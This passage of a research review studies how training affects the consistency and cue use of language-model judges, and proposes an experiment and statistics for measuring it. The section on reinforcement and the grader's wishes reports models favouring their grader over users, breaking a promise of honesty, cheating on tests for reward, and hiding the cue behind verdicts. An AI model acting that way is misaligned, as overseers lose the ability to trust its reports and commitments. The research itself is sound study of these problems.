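Other comparisons also suggest that reasoning reduces the influence of irrelevant cues. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared a model's thinking and non-thinking modes and found that thinking made its verdicts more consistent in every bias test. In the test of preference for longer answers, consistency rose from 73.9 to 83.5. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in five models. With reasoning on, changing a case's demographic details affected judgments less in three models and more in none. Agreement between the models barely changed (alpha was .78 without reasoning and .79 with it).

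These findings don't rule out lower repeatability. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) concludes that repeated calls and reworded prompts test different kinds of stability, and that a judge can improve on one while getting worse on the other. Reasoning could weaken a judge's automatic preference for the first answer and add some variation between runs.

To study evenness across cases, Feng and colleagues also had judges write their criteria once for each question and use the same list for every pair of answers. This reduced conflicts between the two orders by 16.1%, and reduced the number of verdicts that would have to change to rank all six answers consistently by 11.0%. Some of the unevenness therefore seems to come from judges choosing new criteria for each comparison, which suggests that what a judge reasons about matters as well as how long it reasons.

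### Difficulty, length or training?

Longer reasoning could be correlated with less repeatable answers because hard questions lead to both, because extra steps give runs more chances to diverge, or because the training that taught the model to reason also changed how it judges.

Difficulty explains part of the pattern in Hägele and colleagues' data, but it can't easily explain why long and short runs on the same question differ. But that difference doesn't prove that length causes variation. A run may become long because the model has produced two conflicting arguments, and its answer might have been just as unpredictable if its reasoning had been cut short.

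The effect of extra reasoning steps on repeatability depends on how often the model corrects its mistakes. Suppose a judge starts out favouring the right verdict, and each step has a 1% chance of switching it from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Two runs agree 83% of the time after 10 steps and only 57% after 50. If the chance of switching from wrong to right is instead 9%, agreement is 88% after 10 steps and 82% after 50, and hardly falls further. If training doubled that chance to 18%, agreement after 50 steps would be about 90%, so a judge could reason for longer after training and still be more repeatable than before.

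The reasoning may also differ between runs without changing the verdict. *The Stability Trap* (2026) reports that judges checking whether a model had followed instructions gave the same verdict on more than 99% of reruns, while their stated reasons varied widely.

The experiments that hold the model and the cases fixed give mixed results on the effect of reasoning length. Judges repeated their verdicts less often when they had to write a critique first, but larger reasoning budgets mostly reduced variance. This may be because a short critique mainly adds chances to diverge, while a model trained to reason at length uses some of the extra steps to correct mistakes. Hägele and colleagues think larger budgets may help in this way, but they found little direct support. They counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait", a rough sign that it was reconsidering. The count had no clear relation to error-incoherence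 on GPQA, and on MMLU more frequent use went with *higher* error-incoherence.

None of these comparisons varies the training, but Graham and colleagues compared versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on different narrow sets of examples. They asked 175 questions with clear or high-stakes answers, 20 times each, and used another model to group the replies into incompatible positions. Replies from sixteen ordinary OpenAI and Anthropic models contained the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, compared with about 2.4 for a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code. Adding reasoning to the training examples made three of the fine-tuned models more consistent, though still less so than ordinary models. Training can evidently make a model contradict itself, but these models were trained to imitate examples, not rewarded for correct outcomes.

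Feng and colleagues compared the JudgeLRM judges, which were trained with reinforcement learning, with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. On the hard set, the share of verdicts that conflicted when the two answers were swapped fell from 81.5% to 64.3% for the 7B version but rose from 68.7% to 75.7% for the 3B version. M-Prometheus judges, fine-tuned from the same starting models on 480,000 example assessments and comparisons, had fewer conflicts at both sizes, at 52.8% and 49.0%. Training a judge to imitate examples therefore doesn't always increase flips, though it did in Xu and colleagues' experiment. But these flips again come from swapping the order of the answers, and the two families of judges differ in training data as well as training method.

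To separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning length, a researcher would have to rerun the same judge on the same cases before and after training, both with the reasoning held to the same length and with no limit. If the trained judge was more repeatable at equal length but less repeatable without a limit, longer reasoning would probably be the cause of the drop in repeatability.

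## Does training change which cues a model relies on?

If outcome-only reward makes judges biased rather than inconsistent, training should lower their matching ($G$) while their linear consistency ($R_s$) holds steady or rises.

Training changes matching, sometimes by a lot, and can raise or lower it. But the best measurements cover all the later stages of training together, and most of the change seems to come from supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates examples. Two studies of reinforcement learning also point towards bias: later versions of the models gave more weight to a user's misleading hint or to what they predicted their grader would favor. We know of no study that reports $R_s$ before and after training, so a drop in $R_s$ could have gone unnoticed.

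### What a model represents and what it answers

*Represented but misread*, by Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam, applies the lens model equation to language models before and after *post-training*, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The study covers six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Apertus 1.5 and two sizes of Gemma 3.

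The main task was to judge whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Laubrock gave each text a graded score by taking the difference between the log-probabilities of answering "AI" and "human", averaged over both orders of the two options. He didn't sample verdicts, so the scores don't vary randomly between runs, and option order has little effect on them.

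He also wanted to know whether the models had the information they needed. Each layer of a model turns the text into a long list of numbers. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on those numbers. If the probe can separate AI-written texts from human-written ones, the model represents the difference, whether or not it uses that difference in its answer.

Given a random AI text and a random human text, a typical probe rated the AI text as more AI-like about 83% of the time for chats, 97% for newspaper segments and over 99% for textbook summaries. (We converted the percentages here and below from the paper's sensitivity score, $d'$.) The models' own answers mostly scored close to 50%, and the finished Qwen3 scored only 24% on the newspaper segments. Qwen3 must have been treating signs of human writing as signs of AI, because a general lean towards answering "human" would shift the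 scores of all texts alike and so couldn't push the figure below 50%.

Classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes, so the information wasn't deeply hidden. Post-training made the answers worse on average, by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to about 40%. It lowered sensitivity in 14 of 18 comparisons between a base model and its post-trained version.

### Matching before and after

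Laubrock measured 34 cues in the chats, including length, readability, variety of vocabulary and sentence structure. Some were features that students had named as typical of AI writing, such as dashes and perfect capitalisation. Together the cues predicted authorship moderately well ($R_e = .56$, or .40 on messages not used to fit the regression).

Most of the post-trained models used these cues backwards. $G$ was −.49 for the smaller Gemma 3, −.58 for the larger one, −.57 for Apertus after supervised fine-tuning and −.61 for Qwen3. Qwen3's base model was already at −.53, so post-training can't explain much of its score. The other base models were between −.28 and −.04. OLMo 2 moved in the opposite direction, reaching +.37 after fine-tuning.

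Three of the models with negative matching treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing. But in these messages, the human writers used more long words and adjectives, while the AI messages had more verbs and adverbs. In the larger Gemma 3, the correlation between average word length and the model's "AI" score rose from −.04 before post-training to +.24 after. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI prose as stiff and formal, though this can't be tested directly with the data.

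The second lens analysis used reviews of Chicago hotels, half by real guests and half by paid writers who had never stayed there. With 15 cues, $G$ fell from .83 to .26 in the smaller Gemma 3 but rose from .17 to .53 in Qwen3. After post-training, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as genuine, although that cue had almost no correlation with the truth (.03). They ignored first-person pronouns, the most useful single cue (correlation −.33).

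Post-training changed matching, but the paper doesn't show whether it also changed control. Laubrock computed $R_s$ but didn't report the values. We can't work them out from the accuracy figures, because the same achievement can come from different combinations of $R_s$ and the unmodelled component $C$.

In the base version of the smaller Gemma 3, much of the apparent lack of control was probably a steady bias towards positive reviews. With $G = .83$ and $R_e = .56$, a judge that followed its own weights exactly would have an achievement of about .46. By our rough conversion, Gemma's actual sensitivity corresponds to only about .22, which looks like poor control despite good knowledge. However, the base models tended to judge positive reviews as more truthful than negative ones, and this accounted for 41% to 90% of the variance in their judgments. The regression couldn't detect this bias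 because Laubrock had centred the cues separately within positive and negative reviews. Post-training largely removed the bias in every model but one.

One result weakly suggests that control improved. Changing whether the question named "human" or "AI" first shifted the base models' threshold for answering "AI" by an average of 1.26 standard deviations, but shifted the finished models' threshold by only 0.30, and the shift shrank in all six models. However, many of the finished models gave nearly the same answer to every text, so a shift would be hard to detect.

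The models' judgments also became more alike. Among the five models post-trained mainly for conversation, the average correlation between their judgments, calculated separately for positive and negative reviews, rose from .36 to .52. Averaging their judgments would therefore cancel less of their error.

Post-training also changed how much weight the models gave to an explicit statement in the prompt. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. The odds of AI authorship are then 1 to 4 or 4 to 1, a 16-fold difference, so an ideal observer's log-odds should shift by $\ln 16 = 2.77$. The base models shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount, while five of the six finished models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. Some of this reflects more extreme scores in general, because the finished models' scores also varied more from text to text.

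### Which stage changed the answers

Developers have released intermediate versions of some of these models, so Laubrock could see when the answers changed. On the textbook summaries, OLMo 2 ranked the AI text correctly in 47% of pairs as a base model and 36% after supervised fine-tuning. The figure was 37% after preference optimisation, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers, and 38% after a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Apertus fell from 62% to 49% after supervised fine-tuning and then hardly changed.

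*These results are therefore not evidence that outcome-only reward harms matching.* In the two models with the clearest record, the harm came before any reinforcement learning. The small effect of OLMo 2's final stage doesn't show that outcome-only reward is harmless either, because that stage wasn't designed to train judgments of authorship. A version of OLMo 3 that went straight from base model to reinforcement learning would be a better test. Laubrock lists it among the models but reports no results for it.

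Supervised fine-tuning can also correct a model's judgments. Laubrock asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, but the base version of Apertus ranked the true statement higher in only 27% of pairs, and the base version of OLMo 2 in 71%. These two models seem to have ignored the "not" and responded to whether the city and the country belonged together. After supervised fine-tuning, Apertus ranked the true statement higher in 100% of pairs and OLMo 2 in 99%, and later training stages did not improve these results further.

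The training examples may explain why one judgment got better and the other worse. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, among about 939,000 conversations. Laubrock's search found no requests to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. The search used fixed patterns and could have missed some requests, so this explanation is tentative.

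To find where the change occurred, Laubrock copied internal states from one version of a model into another. For the textbook summaries, he copied states from the fine-tuned version of Apertus into the base version at layer 16 of 32. Copying the states for the text changed nothing, while copying those for the question and answer prompt that followed it transferred the whole decline. Fine-tuning had mostly changed how the model used the text, rather than how it represented the text at that layer. For the negated statements in OLMo 2, however, copying the fine-tuned model's states for the statement alone, at layer 12, transferred 82% of the improvement. The distinction between representing a cue and using it is useful, but the effects of training don't always fit it.

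### Two thousand labels

Laubrock then fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations. In some conditions, he added about 2,000 judgments of whether a human or an AI had written a news text. The labels were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that more formal texts are written by AI. The table shows how often each trained model rated an AI text as more AI-like than a human one, averaged over three training runs.

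| Labels added | New texts from the same news sources | Local newspaper | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 48% | 47% | 51% |
| Correct | over 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Formality stereotype | 53% | 40% | 59% | 42% |
| Random | 54% | 48% | 51% | 44% |

Training on correct labels made the model extremely accurate on news and improved its accuracy on textbooks, but made it worse than chance on chats. The features that indicate AI writing in news indicate human writing in chat messages. A probe trained on the base model to recognise AI-written news also ranked the chats the wrong way round. Its scores correlated at .68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at .04 with those of the models trained on random labels.

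This experiment is closer to outcome feedback than the rest of the study because each added example gave the right answer without reasons, although the model learned by imitating the label rather than by earning reward. The model systematically applied what it had learned about news to chats, in the wrong direction, rather than wavering between rules. This is the pattern of judge B. The model was almost perfect on news, so a developer who tested it only there would have missed the error.

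Random labels are the extreme case of noisy outcomes. Models trained on them learned no useful weighting of the cues, and their thresholds for answering "AI" varied widely between training runs. This doesn't mean that any one model was erratic.

The experiment shows that a small set of labels can set the direction of a judge's cue use. It doesn't explain the decline after OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, because training on the 20,000 ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce that decline.

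### Reinforcement and misleading hints

The closest evidence on outcome-only reward comes from Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option and measured how much the hint raised that option's probability. Hints included a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B", a false record of the model's earlier answer, and an irrelevant fact about option B. If a model gives B a probability of 10% without the hint and 40% with it, the effect is 30 percentage points.

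Researchers compared models from the Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 families just before and just after the last stage of training, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Hints had a stronger effect after this stage in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights barely changed during the stage. The models hadn't become reliably less confident on the same questions without a hint, so growing uncertainty doesn't seem to explain why hints had more effect.

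Outcome-only reward made judges rely less on position. Relying on position lowers their reward during training, but following hints doesn't if the training problems contain no misleading hints. This may explain why training affected the two cues differently, though Gupta and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Reinforcement learning didn't create the habit. The parts of the network that respond to hints, a small number of *attention heads* that determine which earlier words the model draws on, were already there in the base models. When Gupta and colleagues exchanged the attention patterns in six middle layers between the versions before and after reinforcement learning, the effect of a suggested answer moved 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. (In Tulu 3, some of the first control swaps moved it about as far. Those had happened to include a layer with an important head,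 and new controls without that layer had little effect.)

Post-training as a whole looks better than its last stage. When the researchers gave base and finished models the same plain-text prompts, four of the six finished models were less likely than their base models to abandon a correct answer. The training recipe also matters. Meta's own assistant version of Llama 3.1 was 15 to 16 points less sensitive to hints than the final version of Tulu 3, which starts from the same base model.

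Three things limit how far this applies to judges. First, the models usually had to answer without reasoning. When Tulu 3 reasoned first, the share of correct answers it abandoned fell from 84% to 10% in arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. Second, the researchers tested general assistants rather than models rewarded for their verdicts. Third, every hint in the main tests was wrong, whereas a real user's suggestion may be useful, and giving hints more weight lowers matching only if they get more than is warranted.

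### Reinforcement and the grader's wishes

A model can also learn during training to rely on what its grader seems to reward. Relying on this cue earns reward even when the grader is mistaken, which makes it a poor guide to good judgment in those cases. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intentions.

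In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model is following its grader or its users. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded a compact way of building lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly likes, the model is following the grader. The researchers gave users the opposite preference because a model that learned only of the grader's preference might assume that users shared it.

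The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party each time on short programming tasks. They then applied it to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the versions increasingly favored the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little or not at all.

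In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and it could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

Two runs of the later version under the same belief would agree more often than two runs of the earlier version (about 77% and 84% of the time, against 52% and 64%), because each of the later version's rates is closer to 0% or 100%. One cue also had more influence on the later version. The later version may have been more willing to act on invented documents of any kind, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because the changes for the other pairs were smaller.

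Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. Believing that the grader preferred something shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. Neither result concerns a judge comparing two answers, but a judge trained on labels from a flawed annotator or reward model is likewise rewarded for predicting the labeller's choices rather than assessing the answers.

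### The cues that current models use

Studies of released models can't isolate the effect of training, but they show which kind of error is common. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, estimated the weights that ten models gave to 45 cues on 1,000 fair-trial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. They compared each model's weights with the court's by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. This measure resembles $G$ but doesn't account for correlations between cues. The similarities ranged from −.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to .84 for GPT-5.4-mini, and models with weights closer to the court's were more accurate.

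In a second test, five models judged loan applicants from a historical German dataset. The table's last column shows how well a regression on the cues predicted each model's decisions, where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Similarity to the bank's weights | Accuracy | Predictability of the model's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | .06 | 53.5% | .907 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | .03 | 52.5% | .930 |
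| GPT-5.4-mini | −.03 | 48.3% | .930 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −.04 | 48.8% | .939 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −.25 | 44.2% | .944 |

All five models applied a weighting of the cues quite consistently. The bank's own decisions were harder to predict, at .776. The models' weights had almost no relation to the bank's, so the models performed near chance. This is a very clear case of high control and poor matching, although the bank isn't an ideal standard. Its decisions gave weight to sex and foreign-worker status, which a lender today should arguably ignore.

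Weller and Barkett also told the models how the court or the bank weighted the cues, which amounts to task information. On the court cases, GPT-5.4-nano's similarity rose from −.21 to about .70 and Claude Haiku 4.5's from −.06 to about .63. The information helped much less on the loans, where no model's similarity exceeded .21. The models adopted more of the bank's weight on loan duration and credit amount but not its weight on sex or foreign-worker status. Showing models how their own weights differed from the target gave less reliable results. On the loans, this feedback led Grok 4.1 Fast to approve 99.5% of applicants, up from 37.5%.

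*What Counts as Evidence?* measures the gap between recognising a cue and using it. In one test, two sources disagreed and one had a better record. The researchers asked models which source was more reliable, then swapped the records and checked how often the models' final choice changed to match.

| Model | Recognised the more reliable source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |
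| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 points |

GPT-5.4 did respond to some evidence, since its choices changed by 70.2 points depending on whether reports were independent of each other. The models at the extremes treated the record much the same way in every scenario. GPT-6 Sol always followed it, and Qwen3.8-27B showed no net response to it. Claude Opus 4.7's 33-point response is harder to interpret. It could come from giving the record a steady, moderate weight or from using it unevenly across similar scenarios, and only uneven use would be a failure of control.

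One irrelevant note tested in *The Judge Who Never Admits* was a made-up date. The paper labelled one answer in each pair as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the dates. On creative writing, the swap changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first answer by 71 percentage points, in favour of the "new" text, and its explanations never mentioned the date. For GPT-4o, the change was 16 points on creative writing and 30 on factual questions, and its explanations never mentioned the date either. Random changes of verdict would mostly cancel out in this measure, so these shifts are biases. Two of the six judges often mentioned the date on factual questions, Gemma 3 in 46% of explanations and Qwen3 in 57%, but the dates still swayed their verdicts. These judges are now old, and newer ones may do better.

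## How could control and matching be measured in a trained model?

One experiment could measure both control and matching with existing methods. A researcher would train copies of one model on the same cases, changing only the feedback each copy gets, and then have every copy judge each new case many times. We know of nobody who has run this experiment.

Measuring control and matching takes more care than training the model, because with too few cases a judge with poor control also appears to have poor knowledge, and a hasty analyst could mistake inconsistency for bias.

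### One model, four kinds of training

The copies should start from a base model that has had no reinforcement learning. Base models often don't answer in the requested format, so all the copies would first get the same brief training in that format, using examples unrelated to the task. They would then train in four ways.

| Training | What the model learns from | What the comparison is for |
|---|---|---|
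| Supervised labels | Imitating the correct verdict | Gives the same information as the reward, by another method |
| Outcome-only reward | 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one | The method in question |
| Outcome reward plus task information | The same reward, with the true cue weights stated in the prompt | Shows whether knowing the weights improves control |
| Reward for shuffled labels | 1 for matching a label taken from another case | Shows what training does when the reward carries no information |

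The shuffled labels matter because reinforcement learning can make a model settle on one answer by chance. If reruns also agree more after training on shuffled labels, the researcher can't attribute the increase to correct outcomes. The researcher should reshuffle the labels on every pass through the cases, or the model might memorise them.

*Represented but misread* used a similar design with imitation instead of reward. One comparison group practised judging whether a news text was about politics, business or society, in the same layout. Its authorship judgments on the three main sets of texts stayed about where ordinary fine-tuning had left them, so practice at judging did not explain the effect of the authorship labels. The models trained on random labels differed so much between training runs that a single run of each kind would be weak evidence, and five would be a reasonable minimum.

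A judge trained by reward usually writes reasoning first, whereas a judge trained on labels may learn to answer at once. To keep this difference out of the comparison, the researcher could run the experiment once with every copy giving only a verdict, and once with every copy first writing its own reasoning up to a fixed length. In the second version, the supervised copy would learn only from the verdict.

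### The tasks

In the main task, the model reads six measurements (the cues) from an invented machine and predicts whether its output will be high or low. The researcher draws the cues independently, weights them in the proportions 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, adds random noise to the weighted sum, and labels the top half "high". The measurements should have meaningless names, because Adelman found that a task's content can serve as task information. A judge that weighed all six cues equally would have a $G$ of about .75, so there is room for matching to improve or decline.

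One version of the task would have a predictability ($R_e$) of .95 and the other .60. With perfect use of the cues, verdicts would be right about 90% of the time in the first and 70% in the second. Both versions need the same number of cues because, in studies cited in the overview by Kaufmann and colleagues, people's inconsistency depended on how many cues they had as well as on how uncertain the task was.

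The task as described would give bias little chance to develop, because a judge loses reward by using the wrong cues when the cues are independent and the labels are correct. The researcher could make one worthless cue correlate at .80 with the best cue in the training cases and remove the correlation in the test cases. A judge that split the best cue's weight equally between the two would have a $G$ of .97 on cases like those in training but .86 on the test cases.

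The experiment also needs a natural task, since judging six numbers is not much like judging an essay. The Chicago hotel reviews in *Represented but misread* would work well. They are public, a list of 15 cues already exists for them, and the truth (whether a real guest wrote the review) doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Human ratings would be a weaker standard. Petrasch, in *Assessing Accuracy and Cue Utilization in AI Judgments*, warns that only correlating a model's judgments with a human criterion can lead to wrong conclusions. For example, a model could agree with people because it makes the same mistakes. The base model may already have been trained on the hotel reviews, but all the copies would share that advantage.

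The synthetic task would take 40 training runs, with five runs for each combination of four kinds of training and two levels of predictability. If the researcher saved five checkpoints from each run and had every checkpoint judge each of 1,000 new cases 20 times, there would be four million judgments, which is manageable for a small model giving short answers.

### What each answer predicts

The researcher would use the 20 judgments of each case to calculate test–retest reliability ($r_{JJ}$), linear consistency ($R_s$), matching ($G$) and level bias. When half the test cases are high and half are low, level bias is how far the share of "high" verdicts is from 50%. $R_s$ appears twice in the table, once for single runs and once for the average of all 20, because the two can change differently.

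| Effect of outcome-only reward | $r_{JJ}$ | $R_s$, single runs | $R_s$, averaged runs | $G$ on new cases | Level bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments vary more between runs | Falls | Falls | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Cue use is repeatable but uneven across cases | Holds or rises | Falls | Falls | Holds | Holds |
| The judge steadily uses the wrong cues | Rises | Holds or rises | Holds or rises | Falls | May grow |
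| Knowledge and control both improve | Rises | Rises | Holds or rises | Rises | Holds or shrinks |
| The judge gains only a constant lean | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Grows |

These changes are measured from the starting model. To attribute them to the reward, the researcher would also have to show that they are larger than the changes in the supervised copies. If $G$ falls equally in the reward-trained and supervised copies, the labels caused the fall, not the way the model learned from them.

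If the explanation from human learning is right, noisy outcomes should also lower $R_s$ more when predictability is .60 than when it is .95, and task information should recover much of the loss. The mathematics of reward suggests instead that training should make reruns agree more at both levels, though agreement may rise more slowly at .60.

Researchers could test control more directly by having every copy judge the test cases again after training, with the correct weights in the prompt. If a judge can state those weights but its $R_s$ is still low, ignorance of the weights is no longer a good explanation. The judge might still be bad at arithmetic, so researchers should also check whether it can compute a weighted sum when that is its only task.

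In the synthetic task, nothing except the cues predicts the outcome, so the unmodelled component $C$ is close to zero by design. A fall in $R_s$ therefore can't come from valid information that the researcher overlooked, as it can with the hotel reviews.

### Why averages and single runs are both necessary

It is natural to average the 20 judgments of each case before fitting a regression, since the average is less noisy. But if the question is whether training added noise, averaging removes most of what the researcher wants to measure. With $m$ runs, the linear consistency of the average is

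$$\bar{R}_s = \frac{R_s}{\sqrt{r_{JJ} + (1-r_{JJ})/m}}$$

Two judges can both have an $R_s$ of .60 on a single run for different reasons. The first is erratic, with an $r_{JJ}$ of .40. Averaging 20 runs raises its $R_s$ to .91, and someone who saw only the averages would conclude that its control was excellent. The second gives identical scores on every run but weighs the cues differently from case to case, so averaging leaves its $R_s$ at .60.

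Single runs can't distinguish these judges either, because both have the same score. Comparing single runs with their average can, because the part of the shortfall that averaging removes is the between-run component of the lens model's three-way split of variance.

The averages across runs are better for estimating the weights and $G$, because noise between runs only makes those estimates less precise. $R_s$ should be estimated from the single runs.

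Reliability ($r_{JJ}$) compares variation between runs with variation between cases, so it can fall when a judge starts giving nearly the same score to everything, even if its reruns barely differ. This is a realistic danger, since in 23 of 36 conditions in *Represented but misread*, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Reporting the raw variance between runs alongside $r_{JJ}$ would reveal the problem.

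### How chance inflates consistency

A regression always finds some pattern in the cases it was fitted to, including patterns that are there by accident. As Giles (2014) shows, even when the cues have no relation to the judgments, the expected value of $R^2$ is

$$E[R^2] = \frac{k}{n-1}$$

for $k$ cues and $n$ cases. (Giles counts the intercept as one of the $k$, so the formula there has $k-1$ on top.) With 34 cues and 300 texts this is .114, which corresponds to an $R$ of about .34. A judge that scored texts by rolling dice would therefore seem to have some control.

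Those are the numbers of cues and chat messages in *Represented but misread*, where $R_e$ fell from .56 to .40 when Laubrock tested the regression on new chats. For the hotel reviews, with 15 cues, $R_e$ fell only from .56 to .55 on new texts. The two tasks had looked equally predictable before these tests.

*Cross-validation* does this systematically. The researcher divides the cases into, say, ten groups, fits the weights on nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats until every group has been predicted. Related cases have to stay in the same group. Laubrock kept all the texts derived from one human original together, and a researcher using the reviews should do the same with all the reviews of one hotel.

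Cross-validation slightly overcorrects, because it measures how well the *estimated* weights predict new cases, while the lens model is about the judge's true weights. *Adjusted* $R^2$ is closer to the second. CBU statistics Wiki's *How do I adjust R-squared for the number of predictors* gives the formula:

$$R^2_{\text{adj}} = 1 - (1-R^2)\frac{n-1}{n-k-1}$$

For the chats, it lowers .56 to about .47, which is still above the cross-validated .40. Formulas can also estimate the cross-validated figure without refitting. In *Estimation Methods for Cross-Validation Prediction Accuracy*, Walker (2007) compared four of them and found Browne's the most accurate in 8 of 9 data sets. With six cues and 1,000 cases, the choice hardly matters.

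### How poor control can look like poor knowledge

The same accidents lower the estimate of $G$. When a judge is inconsistent, a regression can't recover its weights precisely, and errors in the weights make them look less like the right ones. If the researcher knows the true weights, as in the synthetic task, and the cues are uncorrelated, each estimated weight has an error variance of about $(1-R_s^2)/n$. With $k$ cues, the errors add about $(1-R_s^2)k/n$ to the variance of the predicted judgments. They don't line up with the truth, so they dilute the correlation:

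$$G_{\text{observed}} \approx G\sqrt{\frac{R_s^2}{R_s^2 + (1-R_s^2)\,k/n}}$$

With four cues and 50 cases, an $R_s$ of .90 gives a square root of .99, and an $R_s$ of .50 gives .90. Suppose training lowers a judge's control ($R_s$) from .90 to .50 but leaves its knowledge unchanged.

| | True $R_s$ | $R_s$ in the sample | True $G$ | Estimated $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | .90 | .91 | .95 | .94 |
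| After training | .50 | .56 | .95 | .85 |

The loss of control looks smaller than it was, and knowledge appears to have been lost when it was not. Many of the human experiments were about this size.

The errors in $G$ and $R_s$ cancel when the two estimates are multiplied. After training, estimated $G$ times in-sample $R_s$ is .475, the same as .95 × .50. The errors cancel because $G R_s$ equals the correlation between the judgments and the best linear prediction of the truth, and in the synthetic task the researcher knows that prediction without fitting anything. The product is therefore a useful check. A small sample distorts only how the analysis divides a judge's shortcomings between knowledge and control, but the experiment is meant to measure that division.

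Using more cases removes most of this underestimate of $G$. With six cues and 1,000 cases, an $R_s$ of .50 lowers the estimate by less than 1%. The underestimate is harder to avoid with the hotel reviews. If the researcher held out five of the 20 hotels, there would be 400 test reviews. With 15 cues, the estimate of $G$ for a judge with an $R_s$ of .30 would then be about 15% too low.

The reliability correction in the meta-analysis by Kaufmann and colleagues would not help here, because it ignores the number of cases. Apart from an adjustment for restricted range, it divides the observed $G$ by the square root of the product of the judge's reliability and the truth's reliability. Suppose a judge has an $r_{JJ}$ of .25 and an estimated $G$ of .45 from 1,000 cases, and the truth is perfectly reliable. The correction would double $G$ to .90, although the estimate was already almost right.

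### Estimating matching with hierarchical models

Psychologists normally run two separate regressions for each person and correlate the two sets of predictions. In *Hierarchical Extension of the Brunswik Lens Model*, Leipold, Schnuerch and Bröder propose fitting everyone's data together. They examined people's forecasts of whether they would remember something they had just studied.

A *hierarchical model* assumes that the judges' weights vary around a group average, and it estimates the average and the individual weights together. It pulls each judge's estimate towards the average, and pulls it further when that judge's data are noisier. If one judge's estimated weight on a cue is .50, the group's average is .30, and half of the variation in estimated weights between judges is sampling error, the model's estimate is .40. This *shrinkage* removes some of the accidental error that lowers $G$.

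In simulations, the hierarchical estimates came closer to the true matching than separate regressions did, especially when the researchers left out a cue or when everyone responded unusually to some items. In five real datasets, most of the difference in $G$ came from shrinkage. Leipold and colleagues concluded that the usual method overfits and that people know more about their own memories than earlier studies suggested.

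The full paper, *Unbiasing the Measurement of Judgment Accuracy* (2025), extends the simulations to missing combinations of cues and wrongly specified curves, and adds an application to judgments of how healthy foods are. It argues that the conventional $G$ can be severely biased in all these situations, which casts some doubt on the human averages from older studies.

For trained models, the "judges" would be the separate training runs, not the 20 reruns of one checkpoint, which share the same weights. Each kind of training needs its own group average. With a shared average, shrinkage would pull the outcome-trained copies towards the supervised ones and hide the difference being tested, most strongly where the judgments were noisiest.

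Another difficulty is that $G$ can't exceed 1. Researchers often estimate the average of such a measure on a stretched scale without limits, then convert it back. According to *Bias by Variance*, this can distort the group's result. Suppose two training runs have $G$ values of .76 and .96, so that the average is .86. On one common stretched scale these are 1.0 and 2.0, and converting the midpoint of 1.5 back gives .91. The distortion grows with the spread between runs, so training that merely gave more varied results could seem to produce better knowledge. Converting each run's value back before averaging avoids this.

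The comparison between kinds of training also has to allow for the choice of cases, because all the copies judge the same ones and a few odd cases could favour one kind of training by luck. Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues make a related argument about memory research in *Type-1 error inflation in the traditional by-participant analysis to metamemory accuracy*, where scoring each participant separately produces too many false positives. A statistical model that treats both the training runs and the cases as samples gives more accurate margins of error.

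With 1,000 cases and six cues, the hierarchical estimate of $G$ should be close to the ordinary one. The hierarchical estimate would help most with the hotel reviews.

### Missing, correlated and nonlinear cues

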